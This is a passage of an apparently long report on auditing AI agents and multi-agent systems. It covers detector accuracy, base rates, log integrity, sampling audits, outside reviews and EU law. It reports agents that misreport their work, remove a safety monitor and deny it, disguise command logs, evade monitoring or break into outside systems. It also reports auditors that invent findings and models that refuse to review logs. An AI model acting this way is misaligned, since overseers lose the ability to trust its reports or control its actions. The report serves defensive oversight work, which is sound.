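| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

Grok's results are not directly comparable because they leave out one of the collections. GPT-5 Nano's false alarm rate depends partly on the cut-off. It gave high probabilities even to many harmless responses, so a higher cut-off would reduce its false alarms but also lower its recall.

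The auditors scored lower on the runs that most resemble the work of a multi-agent system. Two of the collections contain long runs in which agents use tools over many turns. The four best auditors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two collections than on the others, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differ in their tasks and kinds of cheating, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap. The test probably understates the difficulty of the longest runs, because Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens.

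Seeing the agents' reasoning doesn't always help an auditor. When Quan and colleagues removed it from the transcripts, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for the small model Qwen3.5-4B but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen Flash. METR (2025) found that access to the agent's reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but was essential for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which may leave none in the output.

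Auditors can also look for flaws in the tests that agents take. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built automatic scanners for four kinds of flaw: leaked answers, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners, which ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would have been unlikely to find by reading transcripts at random. But they missed other flaws, and their performance varied considerably with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the model.

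Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that human auditors reached an AUROC of 0.59 and fully identified 17% of the sabotage they encountered, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32%.

An auditor that judges each trace separately will miss some failures, however well it reads, because some violations become visible only when several traces are analysed together (Stein, Brown and colleagues, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*).

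### The report of a 98% catch rate

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* described a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. This is almost certainly the study Hall and Thompson published in October. They reran METR's 2025 test with two of its original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones.

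METR's MALT collection contains 10,919 runs on software and research tasks. In the original test, the best auditors caught 80 to 90% of misbehaviour at a false alarm rate of 5%. At the same false alarm rate, Hall and Thompson's best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs when given METR's original prompt.

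MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so one more missed run would lower the 98% recall by about a percentage point or more. The sandbagging figure is less informative about real agents, because METR found no natural sandbagging when it searched its existing runs. Instead, it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove references to this instruction from the written reasoning. METR notes that the resulting examples are often obvious.

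The ratio of false alarms to real catches depends on how common misbehaviour is. An auditor that catches 98% of bad runs and raises three false alarms for every two real catches would have a false alarm rate of 3% if 2% of runs were bad, or 5% if 3.3% were. The same auditor would have a much better ratio if half the runs were bad, as in many benchmarks.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a company audits 10,000 runs, of which 2% are bad. Its auditor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 bad runs and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only 180 of its 670 alarms, about 27%, are real. In general, if π is the share of runs that are bad, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

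share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies the formula to the same auditor.

| Bad runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A rate of 2% is a realistic assumption for serious misconduct, since Transluce found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2% of real coding sessions. In some of these, agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Milder failures can be much more common. More than half of OverclaimBench runs ended in a misleading report, and at that rate about 96% of the auditor's alarms would be right.

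When failures are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real more than catching the last few failures does. If 2% of runs are bad, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it from 27% to 65%. However, a stricter cut-off usually lowers recall too. METR concluded that auditors still had significant room for improvement where people can tolerate very few false alarms.

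Training can make the problem worse if it rewards an auditor for finding something. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors to question models that might have a hidden behaviour. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to train the auditors on models without hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low.

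A company may want to know how often its agents misbehave without having to find every case. Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for this, but not for work in which someone has to catch nearly all bad runs. If the company knows its auditor's error rates, it can correct the count. With a the share of runs flagged, the estimated share of bad runs is

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the example, a is 6.7%, which gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the company believed the false alarm rate was 6%, it would estimate from the same 670 alarms that only 0.8% of runs were bad. An auditor tested on unusually clean runs could therefore give a badly wrong estimate on ordinary ones.

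Finding nothing is also weak evidence when the sample is small. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts someone would have to check, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. They assumed that people notice 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. If 5% of transcripts were flawed, a person would have a 4% chance of finding a flaw in any one transcript, and the chance of finding none in 75 would be 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A scanner would need to check about 120 transcripts for the same assurance.

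### Adding a second check

Suppose the company sends all 670 alarms to a second auditor with the same error rates. If the two auditors' errors are independent, the second confirms 90% of the 180 real alarms and 5% of the 490 false ones. That leaves 162 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the confirmed alarms are real. The second auditor also rejects the other 18 real alarms, so the company misses 18 more failures.

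Two sessions of the same model reading the same trace are unlikely to make independent errors. The third row below shows the results if the second auditor repeats half of the first auditor's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct alarms.

| Procedure | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Both must flag the run, independent errors | 162 | 25 | 87% | 38 |
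| Both must flag the run, shared errors | 171 | 245 | 41% | 29 |
| Either may flag the run, independent errors | 198 | 956 | 17% | 2 |

A second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. If an LLM judge flags Worker B's report as suspicious, a script that counts the files Worker B opened can confirm or dismiss the suspicion without relying on how the report sounds. A person can also do the second check. Reviewing 670 alarms at 15 minutes each would take nearly 170 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000 runs.

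A reviewer who checks only the problems an auditor reports cannot find the failures it missed. Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three models that sabotaged their work, and the automated auditor alone exposed only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts that the auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour, so the scores picked out useful transcripts even where the auditor's own report missed the problem.

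### Where the correct labels come from

Measuring an evaluator's recall or false alarm rate requires knowing which runs were actually bad. Researchers often use LLM judges to decide this too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), for example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 94% of labels, and their averaged label matched human annotation in 92% of the examples that people checked.

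An error rate of 8% may be tolerable when good and bad examples are about equally common, but not when failures are rare. Suppose judges mislabel 8% of the company's 200 bad runs and 8% of its 9,800 sound ones. They would label 968 runs as bad, but only 184 of those would actually be bad. A perfect auditor would flag only the 200 bad runs, so its recall measured against these labels would appear to be 19%.

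Judges can agree with each other and still answer the wrong question. Rodrigues's three judges agreed well on which values an output asserted, with a kappa of 0.763. But when Rodrigues used their labels to count every mention of a wrong value, the count largely reproduced the original misleading result.

Planted faults avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers know what they changed, but they still have to check that the fault took effect. METR found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models followed its instructions to misbehave much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so labels based on the instructions alone would often have been wrong. Planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Xu and Gao showed for failure attribution. Mohl and colleagues planted flaws only while developing their scanners and used natural transcripts for the final test.

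Natural failures usually need human annotation, which is slow and sometimes wrong. METR had people review 2,690 of MALT's runs, including every run labelled as misbehaviour. It presumed that the other 8,229 were harmless, but estimated that about 6% were not. Even a perfect auditor would therefore appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of the unreviewed runs, so METR tested its auditors only on the reviewed ones.

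People may also miss a flaw that a scanner finds. For their final test, Mohl and colleagues let the human graders see the scanners' output, which helped the graders notice flaws they might otherwise have overlooked but made them less independent of the scanners. If a scanner gave a convincing but wrong reason for flagging a transcript, a grader might have accepted it. If both missed a flaw, the test would have counted the transcript as sound.

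Programmatic checks don't have this problem, since an agent's or judge's explanation can't affect a script's result. But a script checks only what its author wrote it to check. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic test accepted code because the code cheated, and the flaws that Mohl and colleagues looked for can likewise make an automatic score wrong. In the code review, no script could determine whether the rounding fault was serious enough to hold the release. That is a matter of judgement, so the label for Worker A's vote would depend on who judged the fault.

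## What this means for auditing a multi-agent system

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several kinds of evidence about a multi-agent system, because researchers understand language models too poorly to rely on any one method.

A workable audit has six steps: listing the claims in the final report, matching each to a record, asking every agent privately for its account, running an outside evaluator, sampling runs that nobody flagged, and planting known faults to measure what the audit misses. A company can reasonably do the first two on every run. It might ask for private accounts only when a run has a mismatch or a lot at stake, and plant faults whenever it changes the agents or the auditor.

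An auditor can use an agent's account of its work as a lead to check. If Worker B admits that it skipped six files, the auditor knows which files to open. But the auditor learns little from a report of no problems, because most agents in OverclaimBench that did incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap.

### What the trace must contain

The company has to set up the recording before the run. For the code review, the trace should include:

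- the request, and the exact instructions and messages that each agent received
- every tool call with its full result, including which lines of a file it returned
- the sessions of any subagents, linked to the agent that launched them
- each agent's first answer, saved before it read anyone else's
- any plan an agent wrote, linked to the steps that carried it out
- the versions of the code, models and tools, so that someone can rerun a step
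- logs from the surrounding systems, such as what the repository contained and what the company released.

Existing logs often don't link agents' plans to their actions. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and one of them often had to work out by hand whether the agents had done what they planned. The trace should also include the agents' written reasoning, but an audit should rely on it less than on tool calls, because AISI has found that models are solving harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

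Full traces take up a lot of storage and take a long time to read. They can also contain passwords or customers' data, so the company has to limit who may open them.

### Keeping the trace out of the agents' reach

A detailed trace is of little use if the agents can change it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), writing for METR, argues that developers should treat agents' transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and treat the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. For the code review, this rules out keeping the log in a repository that the workers can edit.

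In *Who watches the watcher when the watcher is a file*, the blogger slabb relays a Reuters report on two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include safety notifications, and suppressed automatic security alerts. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly said it had not. Anyone who relied on the second agent's account would have believed the monitor was still running. According to slabb, both agents had read too much into a routine instruction, so monitoring can fail even when no agent set out to hide anything.

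Some agents try to hide their actions. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) report that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face developed ways to make a record of their commands appear to show different actions. The evidence of the main violation survived these attempts.

The software that passes tool calls between the agents and their tools should therefore write the trace itself. It should use credentials that the agents don't have, and storage that accepts new entries but no edits. A common extra safeguard is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

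hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes when the text does. If someone alters entry 14, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. The company has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain. Fingerprints cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded.

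The way audit software presents the trace also matters, because text written by an agent can influence the auditor. If Worker B writes that an engineer has already approved the six files, an LLM judge may accept this as fact. The software can reduce this risk by marking all agent-written text as quoted material and listing the tool calls separately.

Rein considers current agents still relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, and recent incidents left a good deal of evidence in logs. But an agent can keep running after its misbehaviour is detected. In one case Rein links to, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to reach an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, yet the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

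### Matching claims to records

The coordinator explicitly claims in its report that the team has reviewed all 40 files and that the service is ready. Both claims depend on what the other agents reported, so the auditor has to list the other agents' claims as well.

| Claim | Where to check it | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The team reviewed all 40 files | Tool calls in both workers' sessions | The workers opened 34 |
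| Worker B reviewed 20 files | Worker B's tool calls | It opened 14 |
| Worker B found nothing serious | Its tool results and tests | This can apply only to the 14 opened files |
| The reviewer approved the findings | The reviewer's messages and tool calls | It approved them without comparing the file counts |
| The rounding fault is minor | Test payments in several currencies | An engineer has to judge the result |
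| The service is ready | No single record | The claims above do not support it |

The list should also cover what the company asked for, because a report can mislead by leaving something out. The coordinator never mentioned the rounding fault. An auditor who started only from the coordinator's sentences might not notice the omission, but one who started from the request would look for a list of known faults.

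Drawing up the list takes a few minutes or one call to a language model. Someone has to write a matching script for each kind of claim, but running it takes little effort. Where possible, the script should check the result itself rather than a message about it. For a claim about uploaded code, this means fetching the code from where the user expects it.

In the code review, comparing the counts is enough to stop the release. The company sees that six files are missing from the review, asks an engineer to read them, and has a good chance of finding the refund bug. But if Worker B had opened the sixth file and overlooked the bug, the counts would have matched. Matching catches missing work and false statements about actions, but it cannot show whether an agent examined what it opened or why it voted as it did.

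### Asking each agent privately

The auditor next asks every agent the same questions: which files it opened, which parts of its task it left unfinished, what changed its recommendation, and whether it doubts another agent's work. Specific questions are better than a general request to reflect. They should also be neutral, because a question like "Why did you lie about the files?" invites the agent to agree that it lied. Each agent should answer from a copy of its own session so the questions don't affect work in progress. No agent should see the others' answers until all have answered, because sharing answers lowered accuracy in the POIROT experiments.

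Worker B might now name the six files it didn't open. The reviewer might say that it relied on Worker B's summary. Both admissions are useful because the auditor can check them within minutes. The auditor should do so, because an agent that suspects something went wrong may confess to a fault it did not commit. Worker A might repeat that the rounding fault looked minor on closer inspection, although the trace contains no further test.

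Only the reruns described earlier can show whether the other agents' messages caused the switch. They are worth the expense if the company wants to know whether its deliberation procedure suppresses objections. The company doesn't need them to decide about this release, because the rounding fault and the unopened files are reason enough to hold it.

Questioning each agent privately takes a fair amount of compute, because each has to reread its part of the run. An auditor cannot use the answers to rule out a failure by any agent. If all four agents say that the work was complete, they may all be repeating Worker B's claim.

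### Running an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator can look for problems that nobody thought to list as claims. In the code review, it might point out that the reviewer approved a report without checking it, or that an objection was dropped without an answer.

The evaluator should judge the final report against the request and the tool calls before reading the agents' discussion, and judge it again afterward. The company can then compare the two verdicts to see whether the discussion changed the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator should cite an entry in the trace for every alarm it raises. Its instructions should also tell it to distinguish an agent that makes a false statement from one that reports a colleague's false statement, a distinction Rodrigues's original judge failed to make.

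A model from a different developer is a sensible choice of evaluator, for the reasons given earlier, and it should not receive the agents' private accounts until it has given its own verdict. The main drawback is the time people spend checking false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when failures are rare. The evaluator also cannot recover information missing from the trace. If the refund bug is in a file that no agent opened, the evaluator can report that the agents left something unchecked, but it cannot find the bug without access to the code.

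### Sampling runs that nobody flagged

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an automated search can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

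Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for further review. Claude reviewed these and found no other case as severe. A company can learn from the first search to sample from the full list of runs its platform keeps, rather than from the runs the auditor happened to receive.

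Random sampling is slow at finding rare failures. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the auditor raised 670 alarms and missed 20 bad runs among the other 9,330. If a person reads a random sample of 300 of those 9,330 runs at 15 minutes each, the reading takes 75 hours, and the sample has only about a 48% chance of including at least one of the 20. If it includes exactly one, the best estimate is about 31 missed failures, but the plausible range is from 1 to about 170. The company can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from risky groups, such as runs in which an agent dropped an objection without opening anything new, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the total.

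Sampling may also discourage misconduct. Gans and Holden model an agent that weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of a penalty and can spend effort on hiding what it did. In simplified form, audits deter the agent if

q ≥ (g − k) / (p × s)

where q is the share of runs audited, g the gain from cheating, k the cost of hiding it, p the chance that an audit finds the violation anyway, and s the penalty. The agent can choose how much to hide, so q has to satisfy the condition for every choice. Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty 50. If the agent hides nothing and an audit would catch it 80% of the time, auditing 2.5% of runs is enough. If it can halve that chance to 40% at a cost of 0.2, the company has to audit 4%. But if the same 0.2 lets the agent erase all the evidence, p is zero and no amount of auditing will work. This is another reason to protect the trace.

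The agent must also be unable to find out in advance which runs the company will audit. Rare audits with heavy penalties are especially vulnerable to such leaks, because they make the information more valuable to the agent. Stricter auditing also leads the agents that still cheat to hide it better, so the company can end up catching a smaller share of cheats. A drop in catches could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment.

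The model fits developers better than their customers, because a penalty here means a lower score in training, which the payments company cannot set if it rents its AI models. Penalties are also hard to reconcile with the advice in *AgentForesight* to keep audit verdicts out of the agents' training. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, which avoids the problem. Most of the tasks that the agents in the Hugging Face incident discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and an agent that stopped earned nothing, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. In the code review, the company could accept "I reviewed 14 of 20 files" as a valid report and assign the remaining files to someone else.

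### Planting known faults

To measure recall, the company needs failures it already knows about. It can copy an old release, insert a refund bug into one file and run the whole team on the copy, which tests the agents and the audit together. To test whether the audit compares reports with records, it can replay a finished run and change only Worker B's message, raising the file count above what the tool calls show. Deleting an entry from a copy of the log would test whether anyone notices a gap.

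Each test with a planted fault needs a matching run without one, or the company will not learn how often its audit raises false alarms. The auditor should not know which runs contain planted faults, and the test copies of the system must stay separate from the real service.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the audit catches 18 of 20 planted faults, its recall on such faults could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents it already knew about, which is reassuring, but a search with 50% recall would also find all four about 6% of the time. Since planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones, the company should also add real failures to the test set as it discovers them, including the refund bug.

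### Helping people read the trace

Several of these steps end with a person reading a long trace. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight developers, who usually tried to understand the whole run first, then looked for the failure, then worked out how it happened. All eight found the first stage mentally demanding. One pointed out that judging an agent's action on its own can mislead, because a later action may make up for an earlier failure.

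DiLLS, the tool that came out of these interviews, summarises a run in three layers. The top layer covers the overall plan and its execution, the middle layer covers individual actions and their outcomes, and the bottom layer covers the logged operations. For the code review, a person might start with the top-layer summary, "two workers review the files, a reviewer approves, the coordinator reports", then open the entry for Worker B's review and see its 14 tool calls.

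Twelve developers diagnosed a faulty system using DiLLS and a simplified version that showed only the bottom layer, without the summaries. They found an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the simplified version, and reported a lower workload with DiLLS. The gain of about 63% is useful, but it comes from a small group and only from systems in which one agent directs the others. The count also doesn't show how many real failures the developers missed or how many of their findings were wrong.

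DiLLS gets its summaries by querying the system in natural language. If a summary relied on Worker B's message, the middle layer would show that Worker B had reviewed 20 files, and a hurried reader might never open the layer below. A safer design would show the number of files Worker B opened, taken from the tool calls, next to the summary.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Outside reviewers depend on the information they receive. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.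 Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

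So the reviewers could test whether the conclusion followed from the report and draw on what they knew about the models' abilities, but they could not search the transcripts for incidents that the report omitted. An outside reviewer of the payments release who had only the coordinator's report and a description of the team would be in a similar position. The reviewer could object that nobody had shown how the files were counted, but could not discover that the true number was 34.

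METR had found a more concrete mistake in Anthropic's previous report, from February. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model and counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

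More access allowed a more specific judgement. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a November review of another section of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

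Readers cannot fully check an outside auditor's judgement when the evidence behind it is redacted. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR had also secured the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. A company that hires an outside auditor should agree to similar terms and give the auditor the full list of runs, so that the auditor can choose which ones to read.

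Anthropic's risk report also contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". As with the code review, an objection from Claude would be worth following up, but its approval would be weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most relevant duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run, which includes interpreting their output correctly, overriding that output and stopping the system.

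None of these duties applied yet in December 2026, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A team of agents that reviews payment software would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides who can borrow money would.

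The Act's articles on logging and oversight do not mention an AI system's own account of what it did. The closest provision, in Article 14, is that the people overseeing a system should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, such as a false report of completed work. Article 12 does not require companies to store logs where the system cannot alter them. Article 15 requires protection against tampering by unauthorised third parties, but an agent that edits its own log is not obviously one.

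Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, so it would not cover the payments company, however many agents the company ran. An audit of the developer might help the payments company choose a model, but the company would still have to check for itself whether Worker B had opened the files.
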